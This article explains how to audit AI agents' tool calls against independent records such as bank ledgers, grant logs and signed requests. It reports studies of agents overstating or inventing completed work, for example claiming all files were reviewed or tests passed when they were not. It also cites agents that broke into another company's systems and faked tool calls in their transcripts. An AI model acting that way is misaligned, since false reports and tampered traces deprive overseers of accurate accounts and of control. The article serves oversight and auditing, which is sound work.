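# Auditing AI agents that use external tools: verifying the request, its authorisation and its acceptance

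## What an auditor of an agent's action has to establish

An AI agent consists of a language model that acts by calling tools and the software that runs the model. The tools connect the model to systems that other people run, such as mail servers, databases and banks, so an agent can send a message, change a customer's record or move money. An auditor uses records to establish afterwards which of these actions the agent took and whether it had permission to take them. The agent's operator is the organisation that deploys and runs it. The receiving system is the outside service that gets the agent's request and changes its own state.

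Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A growing share of those tools take actions. Auditors had to check other people's claims that something happened long before these tools existed, but agents change where the evidence comes from, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. An agent's action may leave no record outside the agent's own log, and the agent often records its own approvals as well.

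### The path of one tool call

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent in its accounts office. A timber merchant has sent an invoice for 4,800 euros, and the finance manager has approved it. The agent's task is to pay the invoice through the interface on which the bank takes instructions from its customers' programs.

The model cannot reach the bank by itself. It works from a list of tool descriptions and produces a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of an operation, here a payment, and its arguments. Nothing has left the company at this stage. The payee's account and the amount are effect-setting arguments, meaning that they determine what the action does.

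The harness, the software that runs the model and executes its calls, turns that text into a request and attaches a credential. The credential can be a key, which is a secret string that works for whoever holds it, or an access token, which is a string that carries a permission, called a grant, from an authorisation server. Either the server signs the token or the receiving system checks it with the server. The request may then pass through a gateway, a component between the agent and the receiving system that can inspect the request, refuse it and keep its own log. Surapani and colleagues describe the model as only proposing actions, so the system around it has to establish who is asking, decide whether to permit the action, and enforce that decision somewhere along the request's path.

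The bank checks the credential and the balance, enters a payment order in its books and returns an order number. The money moves later. The harness passes the bank's response to the model as text, and the model writes in its final report to the finance manager that the invoice has been paid.

Nearly every step adds an entry to a log, which is a file or table where a program adds a line each time a certain kind of event occurs. Hashes and digital signatures help protect these entries. A hash is a short string computed from a file or message. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two parties can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same document. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the keyholder signed exactly that message, but not that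 the message is true.

For the timber invoice, a well-equipped company and its bank would end up with these records:

| Step | Record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces the tool call | Operation and arguments, in the internal trace | The harness |
| The harness sends the request | Request and time, ideally with a correlation identifier (a value that travels with the request, so that an auditor can match entries in different logs) | The harness |
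| The authorisation server issues the grant behind the credential | Grant log: who approved what, and until when | The authorisation server |
| The gateway lets the request through | Gateway log: sender, destination, time, content or its hash | The gateway |
| The bank processes the payment | Payment order, then ledger entry and account statement | The bank |
| The response comes back | The bank's log of its answer, and a copy in the internal trace | The bank and the harness |
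| The model reports to the manager | Text of the report | The model composes it, the harness stores it |

Everything the harness writes is part of the internal trace, and the operator controls the harness, so the trace cannot settle a dispute about the operator's own agent. An auditor needs an independent record, one that the audited party neither writes nor can alter. Which records qualify depends on who is being audited. Zhao takes the audited party to be the agent and the team that runs it, so a gateway or an authorisation server run by another team is independent. That is reasonable if the furniture maker's directors are checking their accounts office. If a tax inspector is checking the furniture maker itself, the IT department's gateway is also under examination, and the bank's books may be the only independent record left.

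Many deployments have fewer rows than this. An agent that holds a plain key and connects directly to the bank leaves no grant log or gateway log.

A record can also exist but be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database while the log notes only that a call took place, without the query or the data returned. The paper classes this action as covered but not recoverable, because it appears in the record but nobody can reconstruct it. More detailed logging need not slow an agent much. Aegis, a tool that intercepts calls before they run, recorded each call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a typical model's own computation takes one to thirty seconds. However detailed, such a log is still the operator's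 own record.

### Three questions about one payment

An auditor has to establish that this agent issued the request, that a valid authorisation covered that exact payment, and that the bank accepted the request and carried it out. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so the auditor has to check each one, even though inferring all three from one would do no harm in most runs.

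Suppose the agent stalls and a bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand, using the same bank credential. The finance manager had approved this payment and the merchant has the money, but the agent did not send the request, even if it later reports that it did. A mistake about who paid matters more when a person makes a fraudulent payment through the shared credential and the agent is blamed. In a worked audit of emails that Zhao constructs for teaching, one message stays unresolved because a person may have used the agent's account.

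Now suppose the agent does send the request and the bank pays 4,800 euros, but to an account number the agent took from a forged email about "new bank details". The manager had approved payment to the merchant's old account. The bank may have had no way to notice, since the token was genuine and in date and its scope (the range of actions it permits) covered payments in general.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing. Most credentials come closer to proving the requester's identity than their authorisation. A plain key proves only that the requester has the key, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. A workload identity, a credential for a running program, proves which program is calling but not on whose behalf.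 Delegated tokens under OAuth, the standard by which a user lets a program act for them, come closest to proving authorisation, but an ordinary scope, such as permission to send email, does not specify a recipient or limit the content.

Finally, an agent may send the approved request with the right account number and receive an order number from the bank. The agent reports the invoice as paid, but two hours after issuing the order number, the bank rejects the order because the account is short of funds. The bank records acceptance and execution as separate events, sometimes hours or days apart, so an auditor who checks only the acknowledgement has not established that the payment was made.

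An auditor needs different records to establish who made a request, whether it was permitted and what its outcome was. The authorisation server's log is evidence of the permission, and the bank's ledger is evidence of the outcome. To establish who made the request, the auditor needs an identifier, in the gateway's log or the bank's, that ties it only to this agent. The agent's configuration can't establish any of the three. It lists the tools the agent could use, but, as Zhao notes, only the record of a run shows what the agent did.

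### Claims that an auditor can check

Operators usually make general claims about their agents rather than claims about single payments. They say that a person approves every external email, or that the system logs every action, and an auditor has to turn such a claim into one that can be tested against records. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version; the actions and period it covers; the required records, which must be obtainable from named writers; and the rule for reaching a decision. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

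A furniture maker might claim in a brochure that "our agent pays only approved invoices". An auditable version would state that every payment the accounts agent sent through the bank's interface between 1 and 30 September 2026 complied with version 2 of the payments policy. That version requires a grant, approved beforehand by the finance manager, that names the payee's account and the amount. The auditor would check the claim against the harness's log, the authorisation server's grant log and the bank's record of orders and payments. This claim is narrower than the brochure's because it doesn't cover payments made in other months or through other banks, or whether the manager looked at the invoice before approving the grant.

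The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that a payment within its scope broke the policy. If the breach consists in something missing, such as a grant, then the log that should contain the grant has to be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every payment within its scope, and each payment complied.
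- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

One unauthorised payment is enough to contradict the September claim. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. If the agent made forty payments, the auditor needs forty matching grants and some reason to believe that the agent made no other payments. If the authorisation server's log for the afternoon when the timber merchant was paid has been lost, the auditor can report a record-keeping problem but not a breach, because the grant may have existed.

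The third verdict comes from Nian and colleagues, who apply it to single actions. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, no one can decide compliance from the record, however many events it holds. If a grant log stored the approver and the amount but not the payee's account, the September claim would be undecidable for every payment in the month, including the honest ones. Whoever designs a log therefore decides, perhaps without knowing it, which disputes an auditor will be able to settle from it.

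Much of this structure comes from accountancy. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, in which a practitioner checks a statement against criteria. Before accepting the job, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence is obtainable. Zhao uses the policy as the criteria and the named records as the evidence. A second standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened, from completeness, which means that every event that happened is recorded. The distinction matters a good deal for logs because a log can satisfy either one and fail the other. An auditor tests occurrence by checking entries in the agent's log against the bank statement, and completeness by checking entries in the bank statement against the log.

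Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would address, and does not present the verdicts as assurance opinions. Without a materiality threshold, a single unmatched payment of ten euros is enough under the strict rule to deny support to the whole claim, whereas a financial auditor would ask whether ten euros is material. The method is also still untested, since Zhao proposes a trial with planted violations and deliberately deleted records but did not run it.

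### What European law requires of the logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." over their lifetime, according to *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after the product reaches the market, and support monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These are the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

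The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A log entry that the finance manager clicked "approve" at 15:40 is evidence that she clicked, but an auditor can't tell from it whether she understood the payment or had stopped reading such requests weeks earlier.

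Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. An agent that pays timber merchants probably falls outside Annex III, in which case its operator would have no duty under Article 12.

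Late technical standards were among the reasons for the delay, and the two that deal with logging are still unpublished. ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the capabilities a logging system needs and its information model, is at the final-draft stage. Zhao reports that it has been at ISO stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, links logging to the Act. The public listing of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that this draft went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. Its status was still "Under Approval" when Zhao checked on 29 September.

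Article 12 requires records but doesn't specify which of them would settle a given claim or who has to write them, which leaves a gap for an auditor of agents. The European draft's definitions suggest that the standard addresses a different question. CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatically generated logs, enough of an AI system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also uses "integrity" to mean accuracy and completeness together, while Zhao uses it to mean that a record has not changed since it was written, and treats completeness separately. A furniture maker could meet the draft's definition of traceability with the harness's log alone, but an auditor would still need the bank's ledger to check the timber merchant's 4,800 euros.

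## Why the agent's own record is not enough

The furniture maker's harness stores two kinds of evidence about the timber payment: the model's closing report to the finance manager, and the entries the harness added to the trace as the agent worked. Nothing ensures that the model's report matches what happened. Ordinary program code wrote the trace entries, so they are more dependable, although the furniture maker controls that code. In 2026, researchers measured failures in both kinds of evidence, mostly on coding agents, whose work leaves plenty to check.

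### What agents write about their own work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The reports came from a random sample of 500 sessions, with at most one taken from each session and only those within the study's scope kept. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted identifiably more than they established. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

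The developers in SWE-chat had agreed to publish their logs, so the figure may not apply to other settings. It is probably an underestimate even for this sample, because Yang and colleagues left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence but still counted those reports in the 435.

Someone has to judge what the records of real sessions establish. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided much of that judgement in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by setting tasks that could be checked mechanically. They asked agents to review a collection of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or vet a set of mathematical proofs, and then checked the transcript to see which files' content had reached the model. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared anywhere in a tool's output. All the files fitted within each model's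 context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Twelve models did five such tasks twenty times each, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (68%), the agent missed at least one file entirely. A language model compared each final response with the list of touched files. Of the responses from incomplete runs, it classified 409 as falsely claiming a complete review, 213 as not mentioning the gap and 152 as admitting it. Explicit false claims occurred in 36% of all runs and 53% of incomplete ones. The paper's headline figure, that 80% of responses were "misleading", also counts responses that did not mention the gap, and it is a percentage of incomplete runs only. The type of fault varied by model. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 54.

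Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. The tasks were deliberately long, with evidence scattered across many files, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates describe demanding reviews and not agents' work in general.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents ("builders") create, extend or tune other agents. The builders claimed completions that their own records contradicted in 6 of 42 final reports on creation and 3 of 19 on tuning. In 13 of the 33 runs where a builder delivered an extended agent, that agent also reported outcomes that its own effect log or the resulting state contradicted. The records contradicted none of the builders' reports that admitted a partial failure. The numbers are small,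 but they give an auditor some reason to trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

A report can also contain no false sentences and still leave out the one action that matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched reports to action logs in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions and found that, on average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, so much of this omission is unavoidable. They also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The model's lists scored 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

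For 2,327 sessions, the agent's report and log could also be compared with the plan it had announced beforehand. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the order of steps in its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into six types and most reports contain only a few claims. Still, the result suggests that a report is a less reliable guide to the order of events when the agent has done something unplanned, which is often when an audit takes place.

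Users may struggle to notice these problems. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about failures in delegated work, which include false claims of completed actions. The users rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice.

### Mistakes and inventions

A false report can result from a mistake or from invention. To judge which is more likely, an auditor can read the text the model had received by the time it wrote the report, though she cannot inspect the model's beliefs, if it has any. A mistake is the natural explanation if a tool's output gave some ground for the claim, but if nothing in the text did, the claim is closer to an invention.

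Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added calls to a routine meant to create tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent did add the calls, but its claim about their effect was false. Each chunk of instructions began with a comment, which caused the routine to discard every instruction. In another session, an agent reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version of the software.

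Errors like these, in which an agent takes a real step but overstates what it achieved, seem to be the most common kind. Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, and classed 235 (69%) as overstated success. The collection is biased towards errors that users noticed. An accounts agent would make the same error if it treated the bank's order number as proof that the merchant had received the money.

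Other claims have less support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and had never run a test. Another agent announced that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a code change, but its log contained only commands that read information. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not call these reports fabrications, since the agent may have "believed" that it had reached the state it described. That explanation is less plausible when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because the model's context lists the files it opened. Even for such claims, Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent.

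They suggest that training may reward the appearance of completed work, since a grader who sees only a convincing summary can't tell whether the work was done. They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI's account of its earlier model o3, which attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading responses in 94% of the incomplete reviews.

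An auditor's verdict depends on whether the records contradict a claim or merely fail to support it, not on whether the agent made a mistake or invented the claim. Yang and colleagues separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones because an unsupported claim may still be true. Automated checkers can make this distinction less clear. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of them as supported, while the human coding accepted 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. A detector built by Yang and colleagues did better. Judged against their own labels, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

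### What the harness leaves out

All these comparisons assume the log is accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich justify this by arguing that software, not the model, writes the log and records each call as it happens. That is a good reason to prefer the log to the model's own account, but it doesn't show that the software records calls correctly.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It also leaves both messages out of the record when it rejects an argument in a call. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the unmodified software 28 times with GPT-5.5 and found tool calls missing from the saved record of 19 runs. Everything in those records was true, and each read as complete. Only a separate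 copy of the traffic between harness and model revealed the gaps.

Since the harness refused the missing calls, they presumably changed nothing outside it. An auditor could still count payments without them, but would lose the evidence of any attempt by the model to pay a forbidden account. Such gaps were also uncommon elsewhere. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But a reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

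Other frameworks offer no better protection. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the software only adds entries, one of them with a checksum, but the framework's own software writes the log. The other thirteen kept nothing similar. The audit used a language model that read the source code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last. No human checked the verdicts on this property.

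Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still spot a false or incomplete trace. They used fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on failures in production and six taken from a public set of real software bugs. Five harnesses each did every task twice, which gave 140 main runs. Three models from different vendors then read the records. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, both recorded by the benchmark itself.

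Claude Sonnet 5 identified what had gone wrong in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%, but none exceeded 17% when given only the final code. Five people each read one record per task, and their majority answer was right for 11 of the 14 tasks. The models' scores may be somewhat too high, because human graders who rechecked a sample of the answers were stricter than the model graders.

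The same models overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label them as corroborated if they came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness itself filed. A mechanical rule put the corroborated share at 69% for Sonnet, 41% for Gemini and 48% for DeepSeek, while the models' own labels put it 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations did not appear in the material. Before a further set of runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, Dai and colleagues predicted that the gap between Sonnet's labels and the rule would be at least 10 points, and it was 30.

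They then altered 115 of the records in one place each, by removing an item, changing one (such as turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding something that never happened. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy, without knowing which. The human result was the majority judgement of the three people who read each copy.

| Reader | Called altered copies altered | Called clean originals altered |
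|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% comes with many false alarms. If someone had altered 5 traces out of 100, Gemini would, at these rates, flag about four of them along with some 40 unaltered ones. Sonnet would flag two or three of the altered traces and about five unaltered ones. Clumsier tampering might be easier to spot, because the researchers revised their alterations until a strong model that saw both copies side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. The size of the change made little difference to Sonnet, which caught between 44% and 53% in each quarter of the changes, ranked by size.

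### What hashes, signatures and checkpoints prove

Operators who want to show that their logs are trustworthy usually seal them in some way. The simplest seal is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 12 in the furniture maker's trace records the request to pay 4,800 euros, and entry 13 records the bank's response together with the hash of entry 12. If a bookkeeper later changes the amount in entry 12 to 4,300, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 13. But a chain on its own won't reveal the change if he also recomputes the hash in entry 13 and in every entry after it, which takes a short program and permission to write to the file.

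A signature on the latest hash makes this harder. The bookkeeper now needs the private key as well. But the harness, or whoever runs it, holds that key. The operator can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, and the new version will verify as well as the old one did. (A receipt that the bank signs is different evidence, because the bank holds the key.)

Someone other than the operator has to hold a copy of the hash to guard against changes by the operator. At the end of each day, the harness could send its latest hash to an outside auditor or a public timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that it received that value at that time. This deposit is called a checkpoint. The hash does not reveal the log's content. If the operator later alters or deletes an entry from before the checkpoint, the chain no longer leads to the deposited hash, and anyone who compares the two can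 see the mismatch. Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be changed undetected until the next one. The checkpoint proves only that the entries before it existed in that form by that time, so an entry can still contain a false time.

All these techniques work only once an entry exists. Dai and colleagues tested this limit by giving aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and making it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as a hash chain should, because nobody had changed the file after the harness wrote it. A log kept outside the harness revealed all 28 falsifications.

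When asked directly whether each record was faithful, the two model readers caught most of the invented sentences but could not tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Sonnet flagged all 14 invented sentences and DeepSeek flagged 11. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 honest ones. When Sonnet described what had happened without being asked about faithfulness, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

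### One log, two possible histories

The write-time test covers one harness and 28 runs. Zhao gives a more general argument, using a simple model of an audit. In this model, the audited party writes its own records and may leave out an action, but never records one it did not take. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

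The evidence for the September claim about the accounts agent is forty payments in the harness's log and a matching grant for each. That evidence would be the same if the agent had made only those forty payments or if it had also made a forty-first, without a grant, that the harness did not log. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second.

Any rule that uses only the harness's log and the grants receives the same records in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This argument is the full proof of Zhao's Lemma 1.

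Corollary 3 extends the result to sealed logs. Suppose the harness chains and signs its forty entries and deposits a checkpoint with an outside party every evening. The forty-first payment never entered the log, so the entries, signatures and deposited hashes are identical in the two histories, and Lemma 1 applies again. Sealing can show that the recorded entries weren't altered, but supporting the claim requires showing that no payment is missing. The bank's statement would distinguish the two histories because it would list forty payments in one and forty-one in the other.

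How much this proves depends on the model's assumptions, including the assumption that the harness could omit a payment. The second history would be impossible if an outside engineer had reviewed the harness's code and confirmed that this exact version ran all month on a machine where nothing else could reach the bank. Zhao's argument allows for this, because it requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, and an independent record is one way to supply it. But the engineer's confirmation would also be evidence from outside the audited party. Omissions can also occur when the operator is honest, as SWE-agent's missing calls show.

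The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful in practice. Both results still hold without it, because dropping it only adds histories that fit the log. Mistakes by independent writers would also make support harder to reach.

A stronger objection is that soundness is a strict standard. The lemma concerns what an auditor can conclude with no risk of error, while financial auditors work to reasonable assurance, which allows a small risk. If a harness has long been accurate, its log makes the claim about September more likely, and an auditor can reasonably say so. But she cannot quantify that likelihood from the log alone. Dai and colleagues could report that 33 of 365 records were misleading only because they had something to compare the records with. Their rate also comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it may not apply to a month of payments.

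### What the trace is still good for

The bank's ledger would show 4,800 euros going to the wrong account, but not why the agent sent it there. An auditor needs the trace to find that out, because it contains the forged email about new bank details and shows when the agent read it. The readers in *Hearsay* likewise needed the harness's record to identify the fault.

The trace gives limited evidence of the model's reasons for acting. Of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, only 670 (11.5%) contained any recorded reasoning from the model, and the median length of those passages was 40 characters. They also cite earlier research in which a model's stated reasoning differed from the process that produced its answer. An auditor can use a trace to establish what the model had read before it acted, but should treat its stated motive as only the model's own account.

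An auditor can also use a trace against the party that wrote it. Zhao proves that an agent's own entry can help to contradict a claim, even though no number of such entries can support one. In the constructed email case, the policy required a grant for each external email with an attachment. The agent's log showed that it had sent one such email to a press address after a click in its chat window, but named no grant. The mail gateway confirmed the delivery, and the authorisation server's log, which was complete for the period, contained no grant covering the email. That single email contradicted the operator's claim about the whole month, whatever other records were missing. The agent's own entry was needed to tie the email to the agent, because people could use the same account.

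Dai and colleagues took their title from the courtroom rule against hearsay, but American courts generally admit a party's own statement when the opposing side offers it as evidence. Similarly, an entry that records a breach of the operator's own policy deserves more belief than one that records compliance, because the operator has little reason to invent a breach.

The assumption about invented actions does matter here, though, because a harness may log a payment that was never made. Agents themselves have also tampered with traces. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An auditor who sees an unauthorised payment in the harness's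 log should find it in the bank's log before reporting it.

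## Showing that the agent issued the request

The bank's records show that somebody ordered a payment of 4,800 euros, and the furniture maker's trace contains a tool call for the same amount. To conclude that the agent sent the order, an auditor has to connect the two records link by link, from the model to the agent instance (the running copy of the agent assigned to pay this invoice).

| Link | Evidence needed | Who should have written it |
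|---|---|---|
| The model produced this tool call | The model's reply, with the operation and its arguments | The company that serves the model, or a recorder between model and harness |
| The harness turned the call into this request | The request as it left the harness, for comparison with the call | The gateway or the bank |
| This credential sent the request | A proof made with a key, stored with the request | The bank |
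| The credential belonged to this agent instance | A register of which instance received which credential, and when | The authorisation server or whoever else issues credentials |

The harness's log usually records what the model asked for and what the harness sent, but Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can omit a model's reply from the log or invent one. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for checking agents' actions before they run, Errico (2026) assumes that the software around the model handles untrusted input and may not behave as intended.

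In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) therefore propose recorders that agents cannot reach, for investigating harm caused by groups of agents. The recorders capture every model and tool call, as well as messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations of work. Each recorder keeps its signing key in a protected area of the processor and numbers its entries, so that a missing entry leaves a gap. Sardianos and colleagues concede that this cannot protect against a recorder that colludes with the audited party; only records from another organisation can expose such collusion.

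### Credentials that several parties share

Suppose the bank's log entry records the account name "accounts-office", the time 15:42, the amount and the result "accepted". The finance manager uses that account from a desktop program to make urgent payments by hand. A scheduled job uses it to pay the rent, and the agent uses it to pay invoices. All three use the same secret string and connect from the same internet address, so the bank's entry would be identical whichever of them made the payment.

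An auditor can look for indirect evidence of who sent the request. The rent job normally runs at night, and the manager may have been in a meeting at 15:42. That makes the agent the most likely to have made the payment, but somebody could have started the job early. A request usually includes a header naming the program that sent it, but any program can put any name there.

Engineers call such a string a bearer credential. Most OAuth access tokens are also bearer credentials and work for anyone who presents them, even if the authorisation server issued them to a single program. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, point out that a program must send its token to every system it calls, and a malicious or compromised system can then use the token elsewhere. A token in the bank's log therefore shows only that the sender had the string.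 It is poor evidence in a dispute between the bank and the furniture maker, because the bank had the string too.

The list of people and programs that use the account may also be incomplete. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", unregistered scripts and assistants that run on shared keys or an employee's permissions.

### Tying the request to a key

A sender can instead prove that it holds a private key without sending the key. These proofs differ in how much of the request they cover. A web request consists of a method (POST, for an order that changes something), a target address, headers and a body. In a payment request, the payee's account and the amount are in the body, so the auditor needs to know whether the proof covers the body.

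Mutual TLS works at the level of the connection. TLS encrypts connections to https addresses, and normally only the server identifies itself, with a certificate that ties its public key to its name. In mutual TLS, the harness also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. RFC 8705, the OAuth standard for this method, lets the authorisation server put a hash of the harness's certificate in the access token. The token then works only over a connection opened with that certificate's private key.

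The connection protects the whole payment order from changes in transit. But the harness signed the opening exchange, not the order, so the bank can show an auditor only its own record of which certificate it saw. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* that the protection also ends where the connection ends. If the furniture maker's gateway closes the agent's connection and opens its own to the bank, the bank sees the gateway's certificate.

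DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specify in RFC 9449, attaches a signed proof to every request. The authorisation server first ties the token to the harness's public key. The harness then signs a proof that contains the HTTP method, the target address without its query part, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the token is tied to the same key.

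An auditor can repeat that check later if the bank has kept the proof and the token. But Fett and colleagues left the body and the other headers out of the proof to keep the design simple. An order for 4,800 euros to the timber merchant and one for 48,000 to a stranger go to the same address by the same HTTP method, so the same proof would fit either. The standard lets the parties add fields, and a bank could require a hash of the body.

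Under RFC 9421, the standard by Backman and colleagues, the signer lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. Any part not on the list can change without invalidating the signature. The standard has no direct way to sign a body, so the sender puts a hash of the body into a header called Content-Digest and signs that header. The bank has to check the signature and compare the hash with the body it received. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the header unchanged.

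| Method | What the key signs | Payee and amount | What the bank can show an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Nothing | Not signed | A string that the bank also had |
| Mutual TLS | The opening of the connection | Protected on the way, but not signed | Its own note of the certificate |
| DPoP | Method, address, time, identifier, hash of the token | Not signed, unless the parties add a field | A signed proof and its own copy of the order |
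| HTTP Message Signatures | The parts that the signer lists | Signed, if the list includes a hash of the body | A signed order |

A signed order is useful later only if the bank stores everything needed to check it again. The bank must store the body exactly as it arrived, because an order rebuilt from database fields may differ by a space and produce a different hash. It also needs the signature, the list of parts the signature covers and their values, and the public key valid that day. It should also record whether it had seen the same signature before, since someone who captures a valid signed request can send it again. A unique value in each signature, which the standard calls a nonce, lets the bank detect the repeat.

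A signature in the log doesn't prove that the bank checked it. Backman and colleagues warn that a server can ignore the result of the check and process the request anyway, for instance because developers turned off enforcement while debugging. Valid requests still go through, so nobody notices. They advise testing with invalid signatures as well, and an auditor can ask to see the results.

RFC 9421 also permits signatures made with a secret that both sides share. Anyone who can check such a signature can also produce one, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the furniture maker or the bank wrote the order. A signature is evidence against either of them only if the sender made it with its own private key.

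### Connecting the key to an agent

The auditor must next find out whose key it was. Many operators already give each running program a short-lived workload identity. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, combines this identity with message signatures to protect requests from end to end, even where the encryption is not continuous.

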